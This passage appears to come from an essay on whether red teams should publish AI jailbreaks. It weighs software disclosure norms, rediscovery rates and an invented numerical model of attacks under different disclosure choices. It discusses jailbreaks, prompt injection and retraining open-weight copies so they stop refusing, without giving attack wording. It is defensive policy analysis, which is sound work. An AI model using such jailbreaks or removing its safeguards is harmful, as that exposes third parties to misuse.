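The first of these has become more popular since language models got good at finding software flaws. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, describes the bargain he used to explain to new members of the security team for the Go programming language. The finder supplied a rare insight and kept it confidential, and in return the maintainers owed a prompt reply and credit. He thinks this bargain may be over, because attackers can get the same insight from their own model. Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, takes a similar view of flaws found with AI. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026)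 quotes him complaining of "enormous duplication" in reports from people using the same tools.

The claim that attackers will find a flaw anyway can mean that some attacker will find it, or that as many attackers will have it as if it had been posted online. The argument for immediate publication depends on something close to the second claim, which can be false even when the first is true.

Publicity can bring fixes if the people responsible have the capacity to make them. A volunteer who already has hundreds of unread reports won't work faster because one of them gets press coverage, or will fix that one only by neglecting the others. A large AI developer has more staff and a reputation to protect, so publicity is more likely to bring fixes there, although there is still little evidence for this.

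Other developers could learn from a private warning, so this premise doesn't strictly require publication. But private warnings go only to the companies someone thought to include. A small developer outside the Frontier Model Forum might not hear of a jailbreak until someone publishes it.

The fourth premise has a long history in cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out rules for military ciphers. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. An army can change a key much faster than it can replace a whole system. Because the design doesn't have to be secret, outsiders can examine it, and a cipher that many experts have failed to break deserves more trust than one that nobody has seen.

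By this standard, a developer should assume that attackers know how its classifier works, and should let outsiders try to defeat it before claiming that it is safe. AI safeguards do badly by that measure because a model with undiscovered jailbreaks is secure only until someone finds them, and the safeguards have nothing like a key, a small secret that the developer can replace after a leak.

Kerckhoffs's principle is advice about what a designer should rely on, though people sometimes stretch it into a claim that secrecy never helps. If a cipher has a hole, the principle implies that the cipher is bad, but it doesn't follow that a newspaper should print the hole while soldiers are still using the cipher. For AI, the principle is a good reason to publish test conditions and results and to give independent reviewers the attacks themselves, but a much weaker reason to post a working prompt publicly.

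### Why software norms may not transfer

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. It followed the debate over GPT-2, a language model whose largest version OpenAI held back in February 2019 because people might use it to mass-produce fake text. Both sides borrowed arguments from software security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding the model was futile, and one of them pointed out that software embargoes often lasted only about a month.

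Shevlane and Dafoe thought the field should work out for itself whether to publish. They asked whether attackers would have got the knowledge without the publication, and whether attackers could use it. They also asked whether defenders already had the knowledge, how many more people would work on a solution, whether a solution exists, and what it would take to get it to everyone who needs it.

Publication helps some attackers much more than others. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it themselves, a range that has been called a Goldilocks zone. Who falls in this zone depends on how much detail is published. The exact wording of a jailbreak helps people with almost no skill, while a general description mostly helps competent people who hadn't thought of that approach.

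Publishing a software flaw tends to help defenders, because a programmer can often write a complete patch within weeks and users' machines install it automatically. Much AI misuse instead exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They relied on people's trust in a familiar voice, which a software update can't fix.

Detecting AI-generated material may not help enough. An attacker can train a system to evade the detector, and a company that wanted to catch fake voices might have to monitor its employees' calls. The most important defenders may also be large technology companies whose own AI researchers probably have the insight already. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in software. They left out the other benefits of open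 science, so a paper that makes security worse by their analysis could still be worth publishing.

The framework's examples were mostly text generators and fake voices, and its argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. A fix to a hosted model reaches every user at once, as with a website, but the developer can get the details of the jailbreak privately, so publishing them does little to help defend that model. The framework therefore supports telling the developer everything, but gives much weaker support for telling the public how the jailbreak works.

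Teams often argue that withholding a result is pointless because another team will soon publish it. Shevlane and Dafoe's most disputable advice is that researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Their reason is sound, since if every team used this excuse, every result would be published. But one team can't bind the others, and withholding a jailbreak protects nobody if a rival has already posted it. The advice therefore seems wrong for a team in that position, though it seems right when the field can still agree on a norm.

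Software maintainers made arguments in 2026 that change one half of Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison, though they weren't responding to that work. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same flaws during embargoes. He argued that every flaw found with such a model should therefore be treated as already public. If he is right, attackers are much more likely to get the knowledge by themselves than they were in 2020.

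The same models also strengthen a different argument for coordination. The Cloudflare analyst Himanshu Anand compared the code of React, a web framework, before and after security patches, and used a language model to build a working attack in 30 minutes. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, points out that if a patch or announcement reveals a flaw so easily, everyone has more reason to release fixes together. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, also from Red Hat, argues that disclosure still needs a process based on people and trust, despite the speed of AI.

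This problem is smaller for a hosted AI model. When a developer retrains a classifier on its own servers, attackers can't compare the old code with the new code. They can see only that a prompt has stopped working.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Whether to publish a flaw depends heavily on the chance that somebody else will find it independently (rediscovery). Two groups measured this chance for software in 2017 and got very different answers.

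*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND report by Ablon and Bogart (2017), studied flaws that a private group of exploit developers had found and kept secret. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), examined public and company records for three widely used programs and a cryptographic library.

| | Ablon and Bogart | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207, from 2002 to 2016 | 2,679, mostly of high or critical severity |
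| What counted as rediscovery | Somebody else found the secret flaw and made it public | Two different parties reported the same flaw to the vendor |
| Rate within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% for the Chrome browser, 20.2% for Android |
| Rate within a year | 5.76% | 10.2% for Chrome, 21.9% for Android |

The definitions explain much of the gap. Exploit developers and people who report flaws publicly may be looking for different things with different methods, so they seldom find the same flaws. Two people who report flaws to Google may be running similar automated tests on the same program. RAND's measure also misses any flaw that an adversary found and kept secret, and Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that this case most concerns critics of government secrecy.

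The other measure is also biased, because people have little reason to report a flaw again once the vendor has released a patch. Herr and colleagues think they have probably underestimated the true rate as a result. The first version of their paper overestimated it, because it counted some duplicates that Google's own testing software had generated. That version also combined the rates with a guess at the size of the National Security Agency's stock of flaws, and suggested that rediscovery of flaws the government had kept secret might account for up to one-third of the unknown flaws that attackers used each year. The revised version dropped that estimate, so it no longer counts as a finding of the paper.

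Both sets of figures are also old. According to Bagnall, by May 2026 perhaps a third of the valid security flaws reported in Samba, a file-sharing program, were being reported more than once. Anand reported a flaw that let anyone buy goods from an online shop for free, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. These are impressions and anecdotes, but rediscovery has probably become more common.

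To calculate a comparable rate for jailbreaks, developers would need to count how often people independently report the same one. They are well placed to do this, especially through programmes such as Anthropic's on HackerOne. FAR.AI's leaderboard indicates how many jailbreaks there are to find, but not how often two people find the same one.

For jailbreaks, the number of alternatives may matter more. An attacker doesn't need the three researchers' exact wording if a hundred other prompts would work. Ablon and Bogart similarly point out that a low rate of rediscovery for software flaws could mean that the flaws are very hard to find, or that there are so many that two people seldom find the same one. In the second case, fixing a single flaw or keeping it secret does little to protect users.

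### A model with invented numbers

A simplified example with invented numbers can show how these considerations combine. Suppose a developer will run a model for 24 months, and a red team finds a jailbreak on the first day. The team can publish everything immediately, report privately with a deadline and publish everything after the fix, or report privately and never publish.

- If the wording is public, attackers carry out 20 attacks a month until the developer fixes the jailbreak.
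- If the wording is secret, there is a 5% chance each month that an attacker rediscovers it. That attacker keeps it private and carries out 2 attacks a month.
- The fix takes 1 month under public pressure, 3 months with a private deadline, and 12 months if the developer knows that nobody will ever publish.

Let r be the monthly chance of rediscovery, a the monthly number of attacks after rediscovery, and T the months until the fix. An attacker has found the jailbreak by month k with probability 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ, so the expected number of attacks before the fix is

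a × [(1 − (1 − r)) + (1 − (1 − r)²) + … + (1 − (1 − r)ᵀ)]

If the fix takes three months, this is 2 × (0.05 + 0.0975 + 0.1426), or about 0.6 attacks. Publishing now leads to 20 attacks in the one month before the fix. The first row of the table gives these results, and each later row changes only the assumption listed in that row.

| Assumption | Publish now | Publish after the fix | Never publish |
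|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 20 | 0.6 | 6.5 |
| The developer needs no deadline and always takes 3 months if the report is private | 20 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The fix lets 10% of attacks through | 66 | 43 | 8 |
| Rediscovery is 25% a month, and the finder shares the wording with everyone | 20 | 25 | 182 |
| No fix is possible | 480 | Never happens, so 21 | 21 |

Under the starting assumptions, publishing after the fix is clearly the best option. Its advantage over permanent secrecy comes entirely from the deadline, and that advantage disappears in the second row.

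A fix that still lets some attacks through makes permanent secrecy look best, because publication gives many more people an attack that still sometimes works. The result is very sensitive to the fix's failure rate, with secrecy beating publication after the fix once more than about 1.5% of attacks get through. Few developers could promise a lower rate against a determined attacker who keeps changing the wording.

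A higher rediscovery rate alone can't make immediate publication the best option. Even if an attacker were certain to find the jailbreak in the first month, a single finder would carry out only 6 attacks before a three-month fix, compared with 20 after publication. Immediate publication is best only if finders also spread what they find. If they share it with everyone, the two options do equally well at a rediscovery rate of about 19% a month.

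The harm from each attack doesn't change the ranking of the three options, because it multiplies every number in a row equally, but it matters when publication has other benefits. In the row with the leaky fix, publishing afterwards leads to 35 more attacks than secrecy. If each attack costs somebody $1,000, better-informed customers and developers might be worth the extra $35,000 in harm. At $10 million per attack, the extra harm is $350 million, and it is hard to imagine a benefit that large.

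The team's fourth option is a partial notice, which leaves out the jailbreak's wording. Suppose that such a notice leads to only 1 extra attempt a month after the fix, and that 10% of attempts succeed. There would then be about 5 attacks in total, fewer than under permanent secrecy, because the developer still had a deadline. This estimate depends on readers being unable to rebuild the jailbreak from the notice, so the researchers' plan to have a colleague spend an afternoon trying is worthwhile.

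The model leaves out a great deal, including the possibility that the private report leaks, and it treats ten small attacks the same as one attack that does ten times the damage. It is mainly useful for getting people who favour secrecy or openness to state which of its numbers they disagree with.

### An unfixable flaw in a downloadable model

Once thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, the company can't fix a jailbreak in their copies. The jailbreak is then much like what Ablon and Bogart call an "immortal" software flaw, which is one in code the vendor no longer maintains.

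Shevlane and Dafoe use an older case, involving locks, to show that the software habit of publishing flaws can fail where a fix is expensive to spread. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. He acknowledged that the only simple and complete remedy was to give up master keys. Publishing was normal in his field, but locksmiths called him irresponsible. Publication did at least let building owners decide whether a master key was worth the risk.

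In the invented example, publishing an unfixable jailbreak leads to 480 attacks, and withholding it leads to 21. The figure of 480 is probably too high for a downloadable model, because a skilled user can often retrain a copy to stop refusing and doesn't need a jailbreak. Publication would mostly help people who can run a model but can't retrain one.

Some defenders can still act. A company that has built a product on the model can filter its inputs or choose a different model, but it needs to know which model is affected and how badly. Prompt injection threatens the product's own users, who can stop using it immediately if they know about the flaw. This is a good reason to describe the attack publicly in general terms. If the flaw is a jailbreak that yields weapons advice, knowing the method doesn't help potential victims protect themselves.

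The red team should therefore publish that the jailbreak exists, how severe it is and which model it affects. It should give the method to the developer for its next release and share it privately with companies that host the model. For dangerous output of this kind, it seems right to withhold the jailbreak's wording indefinitely, though the team could reconsider if other free models start giving the same answers without a jailbreak.

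### A developer that ignores the report

Silence from a developer may not mean refusal. In 2026 Apple limited how many open reports a researcher could have at once, because AI-generated claims were flooding its bug bounty program. According to Sims, in *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports*, the limit initially stopped Bynario, a seven-person firm, from reporting five flaws, one of which could have been worth up to $200,000 on the black market. Apple contacted the firm later. If Bynario had mistaken the limit for contempt and published everything, it would have exposed users to attack.

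A red team that gets no response from a developer should try a second route, such as a coordinator, a named employee or a large customer, before it concludes that nobody will act on its report. If that also fails, the argument for continued silence is much weaker, because it depends mainly on somebody working on a fix.

Suppose the developer in the invented model does nothing unless the public finds out. Silence for 24 months leads to about 21 attacks. Publishing the wording after three months and getting a fix one month later also leads to about 21. A notice that leaves out the wording leads to far fewer attacks if it prompts a fix at all. If it attracts one extra attack a month and gets a fix within two months, the total is about 3.

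If the notice fails too, the danger to third parties is still a good reason not to publish the wording, even as a last resort. Good evidence that attackers are already using the wording would justify publishing it, because publication would then add fewer attackers and would help people who build filters. Without such evidence, a team does better to tell regulators and business customers, who can put pressure on the developer without a copy of the jailbreak.

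### A finding that embarrasses a government

Suppose a government's red team finds that the official checklist for approving AI systems is so vague that two testers can reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot. The finding contains no method of attack, but the minister who launched the checklist would prefer to keep the finding private. NIST's unpublished 2024 exercise produced a similar finding about the agency's own framework.

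None of the four premises for secrecy applies. An attacker gains nothing, so it doesn't matter how fast attackers move or how well the government can keep a secret. All four premises for openness apply to some degree, especially the last, because people may be relying on approvals that mean very little.

Information can be a hazard to one person without giving anyone else a reason to suppress it. Bostrom notes that information helping the police to arrest a criminal is a hazard from the criminal's point of view. An official could cite the "embarrassment hazard" on Bostrom's list to justify secrecy, but the official's embarrassment is likewise no reason for others to suppress the information. The US classification order also forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment.

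Officials rarely give embarrassment as their reason, so outsiders have to judge from how the secrecy works. A few questions help:

- Can the agency describe, at least to a cleared reviewer, who would use the information and what they would do with it?
- Has it told the people who could fix the problem? Secrecy that protects the public should still let the developer or the responsible office know.
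- Does the secrecy end when the danger does, for example after a fix?
- Does the agency publish similar details when the result is flattering?

An agency might publish good results and withhold bad ones for security reasons, because only the bad ones contain weaknesses that an attacker could use. Embarrassing a developer can also hinder testing, since the developer may stop giving testers early access, and they then find fewer flaws. This is a reason to warn the developer before publication and to describe the failure fairly. It is not a reason to withhold the failure altogether, because by that reasoning every tester would have to keep quiet about the failures of any developer that controlled its access.

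The same questions apply to companies. Their confidentiality agreements protect the public while a jailbreak is unfixed, but an agreement that forbids any mention of the jailbreak after it is fixed mostly protects the company.

Many findings are both embarrassing and dangerous. When Anthropic's Mythos found weaknesses in classified American systems, an adversary would have wanted the details, and the agencies responsible had reason to be embarrassed. In such cases the agency has to separate the dangerous details from the merely embarrassing ones, and it is badly placed to do this alone because it benefits from calling everything dangerous. A congressional committee or an inspector general with clearances could read the full report and decide which parts an attacker could use. The rest, including that the agency had left the weaknesses in place, could be published once the systems were safe.
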